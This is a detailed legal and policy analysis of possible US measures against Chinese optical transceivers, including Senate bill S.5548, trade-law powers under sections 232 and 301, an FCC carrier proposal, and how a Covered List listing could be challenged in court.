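Under existing law, some agencies can still use Chinese transceivers in sensitive systems. On September 25, 2026, Republican senators John Cornyn and Dave McCormick and Democratic senators John Fetterman and Ruben Gallego introduced a bill to close that gap. *1700亿市值蒸发* (roughly, "170 billion yuan in market value wiped out"), a 2026 commentary on the Chinese business site Huxiu, identifies the bill as S.5548.

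The bill would keep transceivers made by Innolight and Eoptolink out of national security systems, a legal term for government systems used for intelligence, military command, weapons and similar work. According to AsiaOne's *US lawmakers aim to keep China's datacenter tech out of sensitive government* (2026), another Reuters reprint, the secretaries of commerce and defense could add more companies. The government would have five years to comply.

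Congress itself would name the two companies, so banning their products would not require a new security finding. The sponsors cite China's large share of the market and the reprogrammable firmware that advanced modules can contain, according to a news release quoted in the Williamsport Sun-Gazette's *McCormick, Fetterman cosponsor bill to prevent Chinese-made optical transceivers from being used* (2026).

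The release says the bill extends an existing purchasing restriction on semiconductors and provides waivers to protect supply and national security. The restriction is probably section 5949 of a defense law that Congress passed in December 2022. Mondaq's *Federal Acquisition Regulatory Council Proposes Rule to Ban Purchases of Certain Semiconductor* explains that section 5949 stops agencies from buying products or services that contain certain Chinese chips. The ban came with a five-year delay. The rule proposed to carry it out would require contractors at every level to certify what is in their products, and some might have to redesign them.

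If Congress used the same approach for transceivers, the maker of a switch for a classified network would have to trace the modules inside it. That would be stricter than the Pentagon's section 805 rule, which exempts components.

The bill would not apply to ordinary commercial data centers. Huxiu's commentary says the bill expressly exempts commercial cloud facilities, and the Chinese news site ifeng says private AI infrastructure and telecom networks are also outside its scope. A cloud company that runs classified systems for the government would probably need approved modules for those systems but could use Chinese modules elsewhere.

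Supporters of the bill told Reuters that Beijing could use the devices to disrupt Americans' access to AI tools and the cloud. With this limit, the bill would do little to prevent that, because those services run mostly in commercial data centers.

Investors reacted as if the bill would do much more, but the fall in share prices is a poor measure of its effect. On September 28, the first trading day after a Chinese holiday, Innolight, Eoptolink and a third optical company, TFC, together lost more than 170 billion yuan in market value. The shares had risen a long way before that, and ifeng also blamed profit-taking, a fiber maker's expansion plan and rumors of delays at Oracle's data centers. Citi, cited in Huxiu's commentary, considered purchases for national security systems a tiny part of the transceiver market.

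The same commentary argues that the bill matters more as a precedent, because officials could later widen the definition of a national security system or reclassify commercial clouds as critical infrastructure. Widening the definition would be difficult, because it now covers systems that the government or its contractors use for particular government work. Reclassifying commercial clouds is easier to imagine, but a purchasing law would still bind only the government and its suppliers.

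The bill has very little time left, because it will expire when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first. Its sponsors could then reintroduce it. The most likely shortcut is to add it to the annual defense bill, which Congress almost always passes. Sections 889, 1260H, 1709, 805 and 5949 all became law as parts of defense bills.

Even if the bill became law at the end of 2026, agencies would have until the end of 2031 to comply, about two years after Morgan Stanley expects wide deployment of 3.2-terabit modules to begin. According to Huxiu's commentary, data-center operators usually need 18 to 24 months to test and switch to a new supplier. The five-year delay therefore leaves American companies ample time to build factories as well.

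### Ordering a security finding

Congress could reach private data centers with an even simpler bill. The bill could set a deadline for an agency to make a security finding on Innolight's and Eoptolink's modules, with automatic listing of the modules if none did. Section 1709 took this approach with DJI and Autel.

Members of Congress have proposed similar orders before. A draft amendment published by the House Rules Committee (2021) would have given the secretary of defense 45 days to begin examining optical transmission equipment from companies that China owns, controls or supports. The secretary would have had to determine whether buying it posed an unacceptable risk to national security.

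In May 2026, Senators Rick Scott and Tom Cotton introduced a bill to force security determinations on Chinese technology companies (Office of Sen. Rick Scott, *Sen. Rick Scott Introduces Bill to Restrict CCP-Aligned Companies' Access to American*, 2026). The announcement focused on six Hangzhou firms, including the AI developer DeepSeek and the robot maker Unitree, but not Innolight or Eoptolink.

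A law like section 1709 would considerably strengthen a transceiver ban. If Congress told the FCC to list the modules, a challenger could no longer argue that the modules fall outside the definition of communications equipment. That argument is the government's hardest problem under the Secure Networks Act. The FCC could also defend the listing without relying on a White House panel. But if Congress copied section 1709's one-year deadline, suppliers could use that time to get more models authorized.

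### Section 232 and the argument about dependence

Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962 lets the president "adjust" imports that threaten to impair national security. A case goes through these steps:

1. The Commerce Department investigates the effect of the imports, consults the Pentagon and reports to the president within 270 days.
2. If the department finds a threat, the president has 90 days to decide whether to agree and what to do.
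3. The president must carry out any action within 15 days of deciding on it, and explain the reasons to Congress within 30 days of the decision.

The whole process can therefore take just over a year.

Section 232 requires officials to consider whether American industry can produce what national defense needs and whether foreign competition is weakening it. Dependence on Innolight and Eoptolink is this kind of problem. To use section 232, officials would not need to show that a module contains malware, can disrupt a network or is essential to broadband. They would still have to explain why civilian AI data centers matter to national security, but the law expressly links the country's economic welfare to its security.

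Presidents usually act under section 232 by imposing tariffs or quotas, but they have also banned imports. Jimmy Carter used it to ban Iranian oil in 1979, and Ronald Reagan used it to ban Libyan crude in 1982. A president could likewise ban imports of Chinese transceivers for every American buyer. The Supreme Court's February 2026 ruling against tariffs under IEEPA did not remove this power, because section 232 is a separate law.

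Officials might be able to use an existing Commerce Department investigation. The department sent Trump its report on December 22, 2025, almost nine months after opening the case. In a message to Congress printed in the *Congressional Record* of February 11, 2026, Trump said he had decided to act on imports of semiconductors, chipmaking equipment and their "derivative products". When the department asked for public comments, it described derivative products as including goods that contain semiconductors. A server fits that description, as does a transceiver with a signal-processing chip.

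The first tariff from that investigation, which Trump imposed in January 2026, was much narrower. It was set at 25 percent for certain advanced chips and exempted those meant for American data centers. Officials could try to extend the action to transceivers without a new investigation. But the exemption suggests they were already worried about raising the cost of data center construction, and a ban on modules would be a bigger shock than a tariff.

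Unlike the FCC draft, a section 232 ban would normally apply to every shipment after a set date, so older models would lose access along with new ones unless the president exempted them. It would also depend on where customs officials decide a product comes from. If they treated an Innolight module assembled in Thailand as Thai, a ban on Chinese goods would not cover it. The president could include modules from every country and exempt allies, but the ban would then need the same long list of exceptions as an FCC category listing.

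### Section 301 and the price of a module

Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974 targets unfair trade practices and requires no security finding. The US trade representative must find that a foreign government's conduct is unreasonable or discriminatory and burdens American commerce. Chinese subsidies to transceiver makers could be the basis for a case. The trade representative normally has 12 months to decide and must consult the foreign government and hear from the public.

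The usual remedy under section 301 is a tariff, although the law also permits other import restrictions. The first Trump administration used section 301 to impose tariffs on Chinese goods starting in 2018, and those tariffs cover a lot of networking equipment. They depend on the product's country of origin, so companies have avoided many of them by moving production to countries such as Thailand.

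A tariff might not change what cloud companies buy. Suppose a competitor's module costs $800 and a Chinese one $600, in line with the average price gap that market-share figures imply. A 25 percent tariff would raise the Chinese price to $750, still below the competitor's. The market-share figures combine fast and slow modules, so the gap for any one model could be quite different. But while other suppliers are short of capacity, many buyers would probably pay the tariff to avoid leaving expensive AI chips idle.

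Tariffs are also easy to use as bargaining chips. In August, an industry source told the Chinese magazine Caijing, in an article carried by ifeng, that the tariffs and trade bans threatened against Chinese optical modules in recent years had never been imposed. The source suggested that the FCC draft might be meant to pressure Beijing before talks on AI in September. The first claim is too broad, given the existing section 301 tariffs, but it may be true of measures aimed specifically at transceivers.

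### Who runs the network

On April 30, 2026, the FCC adopted FCC 26-29, a proposal on companies on the Covered List that provide telecommunications service in the United States. It concerns who may operate a network, while the transceiver draft concerns which devices anyone may import. The two are easy to confuse because both involve the Covered List, Chinese companies and data centers.

Carriers need the FCC's permission to provide service between the United States and other countries. Between 2019 and 2023, the FCC denied or revoked that permission for five companies controlled by foreign adversaries and added their services to the Covered List. Carr says many of them still operate in the United States, or could, by selling services that don't legally count as international telecommunications, which he calls an "End Run" around the rules.

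Carriers currently have blanket permission to provide domestic service without applying. The proposal's main change would end that permission for companies on the Covered List, which would then have to apply and could be refused. The FCC also asked whether to limit interconnection, the arrangements networks use to exchange traffic. Networks often interconnect inside data centers, so a limit could make a Chinese carrier's American data centers much less useful to its customers.

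These restrictions depend on who operates the data center, not on the equipment inside. If China Telecom ran a data center with American switches and transceivers, the FCC could still restrict its connections to other networks. If Microsoft filled a data center with Innolight modules, FCC 26-29 would not affect it, because Microsoft is not a carrier on the Covered List. The part of the proposal about wireless devices also depends on the operator. The FCC asked whether listed companies should be able to use unlicensed radio equipment to provide communications services, but other operators could keep using the same equipment.

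Naming Innolight on the Covered List would make no practical difference here. The company might then need permission to offer domestic phone or internet service, but it makes components and doesn't run a network.

With this proposal, the FCC is moving into another area where the Commerce Department had held back. The proposal came less than three months after Reuters reported that the administration had shelved Commerce's measures against Chinese carriers. The FCC would need to adopt final rules before any of the proposed restrictions took effect.

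### The remaining powers compared

| Power | Finding needed | Whom it binds | Time | Could it keep Chinese modules out of private data centers? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exclusion order | Supply-chain risk | Agencies and their contractors | At least 30 days for the company to reply | No, unless the finding also leads to an FCC listing |
| Chinese military companies list | Company's ties to China's military, security or industrial policy bodies | The Pentagon and its suppliers | Purchasing limits from June 2026 and June 2027 | No |
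| S.5548 | None for Innolight and Eoptolink | Agencies and suppliers of national security systems | Five years after passage | No |
| Section 232 | Imports threaten national security | All importers | Just over a year, or less if an existing investigation covers transceivers | Yes, with a ban or a very low quota |
| Section 301 | Unfair foreign practice that burdens US commerce | All importers | About a year | Possibly, but a tariff might only raise prices |
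| FCC 26-29 | Public-interest reasons to restrict listed carriers | Listed carriers and networks that connect to them | Final rules needed first | No |

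## How the ban could be challenged in court

If FCC staff add transceivers to the Covered List on December 14, 2026, the ban takes effect that day. A company that objects has 30 days, until January 13, to ask the agency to reconsider. It may have only 60 days, until February 12, to sue, but the court may refuse to hear the case because the company sued too early. DJI ran into this problem when it sued over the December 2025 drone listing.

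### Who can sue

A plaintiff in federal court needs standing. It must show that the ban injures it and that a ruling in its favor would help.

Innolight would have little trouble proving injury, because the listing would stop it from selling new models to American customers. DJI argued its own injury in *Petitioners' Opposition to Motion to Dismiss* (2026) by estimating its lost sales. It expected to lose about $1.5 billion in 2026, including $860 million from 25 models it had planned to launch. Another $700 million would come from 14 existing products, because the FCC had told private certifiers to set aside approvals they had granted in the 30 days before DJI's products were listed. A transceiver supplier that declares its own compliance has no such approval for the FCC to set aside, so its losses would come mostly from new models.

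It was sensible for DJI to sue together with an American affiliate, because the Supreme Court held in 2020 that foreign organizations operating abroad have no rights under the US Constitution. A Chinese parent company can still argue that the FCC exceeded its statutory authority, but it would want an American subsidiary to join any constitutional claim.

An American importer also has a straightforward case, since the ban restricts what it can import. The injury to a cloud company such as Microsoft is less direct. In 2025 the Supreme Court let fuel producers challenge emissions rules that applied only to carmakers, because the rules would predictably reduce fuel sales. Microsoft could similarly argue that a ban on its suppliers' products predictably raises its costs.

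The government would answer that Microsoft can keep buying older modules, so a cloud company would need evidence that it planned to buy a particular new module and now can't. If officials ban only 3.2-terabit modules, a judge might call a buyer's injury speculative. A manufacturer already spending money to develop such a module would have a better claim.

Under the Hobbs Act, which governs most court challenges to FCC orders, a challenger must also be a "party aggrieved." This usually means someone who took part in the agency's proceeding. A listing has no comment period, so a cloud company that wants to sue should file its own objection with the FCC after the listing. ITI could sue on behalf of its members if at least one of them could sue alone.

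### Why the full Commission comes first

DJI asked the FCC to reconsider the drone listing on January 21, 2026, the 30th day after the listing, and filed its *Petition for Review of a Ruling of the Federal Communications Commission* (2026) in the Ninth Circuit on February 20, the 60th day. DJI claimed that the FCC had exceeded its authority, skipped required procedures and violated the Fifth Amendment's guarantee of due process. On March 6, the government moved to dismiss the case without addressing any of those claims.

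The FCC gave two reasons why courts could not yet review the listing. First, the Hobbs Act lets courts review only final orders, and an order is not final for a company that has asked the agency to reconsider it. Second, FCC staff issued the listing, and the Communications Act makes an application for review by the full Commission a "condition precedent" to any lawsuit over a staff decision.

DJI replied that an order that bans its products the same day is final in practice. It also argued that the text of the Communications Act requires a company only to file an application for review, not to wait for an answer, and that it had met this requirement by urging the full Commission to reject the listing. DJI added that the Secure Networks Act requires "the Commission" to update the Covered List, so the agency can't treat the listing as a Commission act for that purpose and as a staff act when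 someone sues.

The last argument is clever but probably wrong. Congress gave staff decisions the same force as Commission orders unless the Commission reviews them, and separately restricted when anyone can challenge them in court. The D.C. Circuit sided with the FCC on the need to wait before suing in a 1999 case, *International Telecard*. DJI's best response is that the case doesn't bind the Ninth Circuit and that the judges never explained how their rule fits the statute's wording.

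DJI's argument about delay is more persuasive. The FCC has no deadline for deciding these requests. It took 31 months, from October 2022 to May 2025, to reject China Unicom's objection to a Covered List entry. The order's "DA" number means that staff issued it, so China Unicom still had no decision from the full Commission. A court can order an agency to rule when it has delayed unreasonably, but judges are reluctant to do so.

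DJI argued that unlimited delay would also raise constitutional problems. Courts are reluctant to read a statute as barring all judicial review of a constitutional claim. DJI also said that if staff can ban whole product types without prompt review, they hold so much power that the Constitution's Appointments Clause governs how they are appointed. Chairman Carr may have appointed the bureau's chief, but DJI found no record that the full Commission approved the appointment.

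DJI asked the Ninth Circuit to hold the case for six months, until about November 2026, while the FCC considered its request for reconsideration. The government opposed this, arguing that a premature petition never becomes valid and that DJI must file a new one later. DJI worried that the 60-day deadline might have passed by then. Other courts have held that a request for reconsideration suspends the deadline, but DJI said the Ninth Circuit had never decided the question.

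Wiley's *FCC Drone Ban Update Roundup* described the government's motion as still pending in the spring. Autel, the other listed drone maker, took its request to the full Commission rather than to court. The Foundation for American Innovation opposed both companies' requests, arguing that DJI's equipment has all three of the dangerous capabilities in the Secure Networks Act and that Autel's has at least two. Comments closed in May. In August, McNabb (2026) reported that foreign-made drones were still on the list. No decision by the Commission or the Ninth Circuit has been publicly reported since.

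Goel and colleagues point out that FCC rules also generally prevent a company, such as a transceiver supplier, from raising an argument before the full Commission if staff had no chance to consider it. Since nobody can comment before a listing, the safe course is to ask staff to reconsider, then go to the Commission, then go to court.

If the commissioners voted on the listing themselves, challengers would lose the Appointments Clause argument but could reach a court within weeks. An administration that mainly wants the ban to last therefore has good reason to leave the decision to staff.

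### Why other companies have not followed DJI

No lawsuit over the router, inverter or robot listings had drawn public attention by early December, although one may have been filed. Wallsten reported in March that former FCC officials expected a challenge to the router ban.

Asking for an exemption is cheaper than suing, and a company hoping for one has reason not to antagonize the departments that grant it. TechSpot's *TP-Link seeks FCC exemption from router ban* reported that TP-Link's lawyers met staff of two FCC commissioners and argued that the company, based in Irvine, California, is American. Coherent or a Japanese transceiver maker would probably also seek an exemption rather than sue. Innolight has the least to lose by suing because it cannot expect an exemption.

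The listings also change quickly. Troutman Pepper Locke's *FCC Modifies Covered List Entry for Foreign-Produced Power Inverters* (2026) describes how the FCC rewrote the inverter entry in August because of a second security determination. A company that had sued over the July wording would have had to restart parts of its case, and a maker of tax-credit inverters would have had nothing left to challenge.

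### Which court hears the case, and whether the ban continues

A challenger may file in the D.C. Circuit or in the circuit where it resides or has its principal office. DJI used its affiliate's location to choose the Ninth Circuit, which covers the West Coast. Microsoft could file there too, and an importer in Texas could choose the Fifth. If companies file in several circuits within ten days of the order, a judicial panel picks one of those courts at random. The choice matters because the D.C. Circuit has already adopted the FCC's view on waiting for the full Commission. (These rules apply to the FCC. A challenge to a Commerce supply-chain order would start in a federal district court.)

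The ban stays in force while it is being challenged unless the FCC or a court suspends it. A court deciding whether to grant a stay considers how likely the challenger is to win, whether the challenger would suffer harm that no later ruling could repair, and how a stay would affect others and the public interest. Lost sales can count as irreparable harm because a company generally can't recover damages from the federal government for an unlawful regulation. But judges give a lot of weight to the government's security claims, and the harm looks less urgent because older models can still be sold. DJI's request to pause its own case wouldn't have helped it get a stay either.

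A stay would matter a great deal because the full process is slow. If a transceiver supplier asked for reconsideration in January 2027 and waited as long as China Unicom did, it would get an answer in August 2029. In the first Hikvision case, the court ruled 16 months after the FCC's order. A similar wait would put a ruling on transceivers around the end of 2030, even without a separate review by the full Commission. By then cloud companies would have chosen other suppliers for the 3.2-terabit generation.

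An importer might also be able to challenge the ban in its defense if the government sued it over banned modules. In 2025, the Supreme Court held in *McLaughlin Chiropractic Associates v. McKesson* that the Hobbs Act does not bind a district court to an agency's reading of a statute in a later enforcement case. The importer could therefore argue that the FCC never had power to list the modules. Few companies would take that risk deliberately, since they would have to break the ban first.

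### Did the FCC exceed its statute?

This is the most dangerous claim for the government. The challenger would argue that modules inside a private AI cluster are not "communications equipment", or that the word "entity" in the Secure Networks Act prevents the FCC from listing equipment based on where it is produced. If either argument is right, the FCC had no power to make the listing, even if the security risk is real.

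Until June 2024, courts accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute, even if they would have read it differently. This doctrine, named after the 1984 *Chevron* case, gave the government a strong defense against legal challenges. The Supreme Court ended that deference in *Loper Bright*, a case about whether herring boats had to pay for the federal observers they carried.

*Loper Bright* leaves the government two useful arguments. First, an agency's reading of a law can still persuade a court, especially if the agency adopted it soon after the law passed and has kept to it. The FCC adopted its broad definition of communications equipment in December 2020, nine months after the Secure Networks Act took effect, though it only recently began applying that definition to products like robots. Second, the decision accepts that Congress may give an agency discretion. The term "unacceptable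 risk" looks like a grant of discretion to the security bodies, but "communications equipment" does not, because Congress defined it in the Act.

The closest appellate decision is *Huawei v. FCC*, from the Fifth Circuit in June 2021. Huawei challenged the FCC's 2019 subsidy rule, arguing that a telecom regulator had no authority to judge threats to national security. The court acknowledged that it had doubts about this point but upheld the rule. It held that security risks to telecom networks were within the FCC's expertise and that other agencies had contributed to the FCC's judgment. It refused to consider Huawei's objections to its provisional designation because the FCC had not finished that process when Huawei sued.

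That ruling helps the government argue that the FCC may act on security grounds in general, but it doesn't help much in defending a ban on a type of product. The rule in that case concerned how carriers spend public money, and the court relied on *Chevron*. The Supreme Court said in *Loper Bright* that it was not reopening the results of old *Chevron* cases, so the subsidy rule still stands, but another court need not extend the earlier ruling's reasoning to transceivers.

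Decisions since then suggest that a broad attack on the FCC's security role will fail. In December 2024, after *Loper Bright*, a divided Ninth Circuit panel upheld the FCC's decision to revoke China Unicom's permission to operate. Law360's *DC Circ. Wary Of Hikvision Appeal Over FCC Device Denials* reported that Hikvision argued to the D.C. Circuit in October 2026 that the agency can't revoke existing authorizations for security reasons, and that the judges did not seem persuaded. Transceiver companies would do better to argue about the wording of the Secure Networks Act, whose meaning those cases leave open.

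### Did officials have to take comments first?

The Administrative Procedure Act generally requires an agency to publish a proposed rule and take comments before the rule binds anyone. A category listing looks like a rule because it governs everyone who later makes or imports a type of product. If it is a rule and no exception applies, officials broke the law by issuing it without first taking comments.

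The best reply is that the listing only applies rules that have already gone through public comment, chiefly the FCC's 2022 order. The FCC also says it has no discretion over listings, so comments couldn't have changed the result. That is convincing about whether to list a product, but less convincing about the other decisions staff made, such as how to describe the drone entry's limits and which software updates to allow. Commenters could have helped with both.

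A challenger would also compare how the FCC treated new and older drones. Akin Gump's *FCC Seeks Comment on Limiting Continued Importation and Marketing* (2026) reports that the FCC invited comments, due on August 31, before restricting older models of drones it had listed without inviting any. Companies selling new models had no such chance to comment. The FCC can answer, correctly, that its own rules require comments before it restricts older models but not before it lists a product, but that doesn't settle what the Administrative Procedure Act requires.

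If the government skipped notice and comment, it could invoke the exceptions for foreign affairs and for "good cause", such as an emergency. Courts read the good-cause exception narrowly. In 2014, the D.C. Circuit threw out FCC rules on captioned telephones because the agency had skipped public comment over a possible shortfall in a subsidy fund without showing that the shortfall was imminent. Officials had been drafting the transceiver ban since at least August, so they would have a weak case for an emergency, particularly if the ban covered only 3.2-terabit modules. They could more plausibly argue that notice would prompt a rush to declare new models before the ban.

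*Huawei v. FCC* does not settle whether the FCC may make a category listing without publishing a proposal or reading comments. The Fifth Circuit rejected Huawei's complaint about inadequate notice, but the FCC had done both in that case. The answer is uncertain, and I expect a court to treat it as a closer call than the FCC does.

### Inadequate reasons and secret evidence

Even an agency with clear authority must explain its decision, and a court will ask whether officials considered the important evidence and rationally connected it to the ban. A challenger would have difficulty finding someone to hold responsible, because the FCC says it had no choice, and the White House panel that made the decision may not be an "agency" that anyone can sue under the Administrative Procedure Act. The D.C. Circuit held in 1996 that the National Security Council is not an agency under the Freedom of Information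 Act, and the government could argue that similar reasoning applies to the panel.

In *Bennett v. Spear* (1997), the Supreme Court let ranchers sue over a wildlife agency's opinion that a different agency would act on, because the opinion practically determined the outcome. This precedent gives challengers a decent argument for suing over the finding on transceivers. If the Pentagon or Homeland Security joined the finding, the government could more easily show that a qualified body made it, but a company could also try to sue that department.

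Chinese companies have occasionally won on this ground. In 2021, a federal judge blocked the Pentagon from putting the phone maker Xiaomi on an earlier list of Chinese military companies. The Pentagon had relied mainly on Xiaomi's investments in 5G and AI and on an award its founder had received from a Chinese ministry. The judge found this evidence much too weak, and the Pentagon soon dropped the designation.

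DJI won a more limited victory over the current Pentagon list on August 14, 2026. The lower court had upheld DJI's designation using only the unclassified record. The D.C. Circuit found "no publicly stated rationale" for the belief that DJI contributes to China's defense industry and told the lower court to reconsider (Godoy and Freifeld, 2026). The government's lawyers could not supply the missing reasons afterward, but the judge may look for them in the classified record. DJI stayed on the Pentagon's list in the meantime, and McNabb notes that the ruling did not affect its separate FCC listing.

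A ban based on secret evidence can survive in court, and the evidence may even help it do so. Judges can read classified material privately, but they can't accept an explanation that lawyers thought of after the decision. If officials have classified evidence about Innolight's firmware, their finding should rely on it from the start.

In *China Telecom (Americas) v. FCC*, decided in December 2022, the D.C. Circuit upheld the FCC's decision to revoke the company's permission to carry phone and internet traffic. The FCC had cited the company's ownership by the Chinese state, its access to American communications, and its failure to keep earlier security promises. The public record was strong enough that the court didn't need the classified evidence. The court's deference to security judgments would carry over to a case about transceivers, but most of the evidence would not, because one company's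 broken promises can't support a finding about all foreign-made modules.

A transceiver finding would be most vulnerable if it cited malware as the danger but ignored obvious questions, such as how an attacker would reach a module or why Japanese factories pose the same risk as Chinese ones. Innolight could make those omissions look worse by offering its modules for inspection now. In March 2025, DJI similarly wrote to five senior officials to welcome an investigation. DJI says it never got a response and that, as far as it knows, nobody examined its products. The government notes that the drone finding did mention the companies in section 1709, which include DJI, but that doesn't show that anyone examined their drones.

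### Due process

The Fifth Amendment forbids the government to take away liberty or property without a fair process. A transceiver maker would argue that the listing destroys its American business and labels it a security threat, and that it never got to see the evidence or respond.

The most useful precedent for a challenger is *Ralls v. CFIUS*. Ralls, an American company with Chinese owners, had bought wind farm projects near a Navy site in Oregon, and President Obama ordered it to sell them. The D.C. Circuit held in 2014 that the government should first have shown Ralls the unclassified evidence and let it reply, but that Ralls had no right to see the classified evidence.

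But Ralls already owned the projects. A company has no property right in an authorization it hasn't received, and the draft would not affect older authorizations. Innolight would have to rely on the damage to its reputation, which counts only if it comes with some change in legal status. That argument would be fairly strong if officials named Innolight on the Covered List, but weak if they listed all foreign-produced transceivers, because they would not be accusing any specific company. Courts have also held for more than a century that the government need not offer individual hearings before adopting a rule that applies to a large group.

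Officials therefore have to choose between two legal risks. Naming companies largely avoids the objection about the word "entity", but strengthens the due process claim. Listing a category of devices does the reverse. The due process problem is much easier to fix, since officials can send Innolight the unclassified evidence and give it a few weeks to answer.

The decided cases mostly favor the government. China Telecom demanded a live hearing with witnesses, but the D.C. Circuit held that written submissions were enough. The company had been able to make those submissions over roughly 18 months, however, so the case doesn't support giving companies no chance to respond. In *Huawei v. FCC*, the Fifth Circuit likewise rejected a due process claim against a procedure that let companies respond before a designation became final.

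In *Huawei v. United States*, decided by a federal district court in Texas in February 2020, Huawei challenged an act of Congress, section 889. It argued that the section was a bill of attainder, a law that punishes a named party without trial, and that it violated due process. Judge Amos Mazzant rejected both arguments, finding that Congress was protecting government networks and that nobody has a constitutional right to federal contracts. The decision would be a strong defense for the Senate bill that names Innolight and Eoptolink. It is a weaker defense for an FCC listing, which also shuts a company out of the private market, and it is barely relevant to a ban on a category of devices that names no company.

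### Which defects would end the ban

A court that finds a legal error can either cancel the listing or send it back to the agency, leaving the ban in force while officials fix the problem. Judges consider how serious the error is, whether officials could lawfully reach the same result, and how much disruption cancellation would cause. Security claims make judges more likely to leave a ban in place.

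| Defect | Likely result | What officials could do next |
|---|---|---|
| Transceivers are not communications equipment | Listing void, perhaps only for private clusters | Ask Congress for a law or use another power |
| The Act does not allow listing by place of production | Category entry void | List companies by name |
| The White House panel did not qualify | Listing void | Get a finding from a named security agency |
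| Staff lacked a valid appointment | Listing void | Have the full Commission vote |
| No notice and comment | Probably void, perhaps after a delay | Take comments and list again |
| Inadequate reasons | Probably sent back, with the ban in force | Write a better finding |
| No chance to answer the evidence | Probably sent back for the companies that sued | Disclose unclassified evidence and consider replies |

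Only the first defect would leave the FCC without an obvious way to ban the same modules again. Officials could fix a faulty panel or appointment in days. Fixing a missing comment period would take months, and suppliers could use that time to declare as many new models as they had ready. Those models would count as previously authorized when the second listing came, so even a procedural win could keep a generation of Chinese transceivers on sale.
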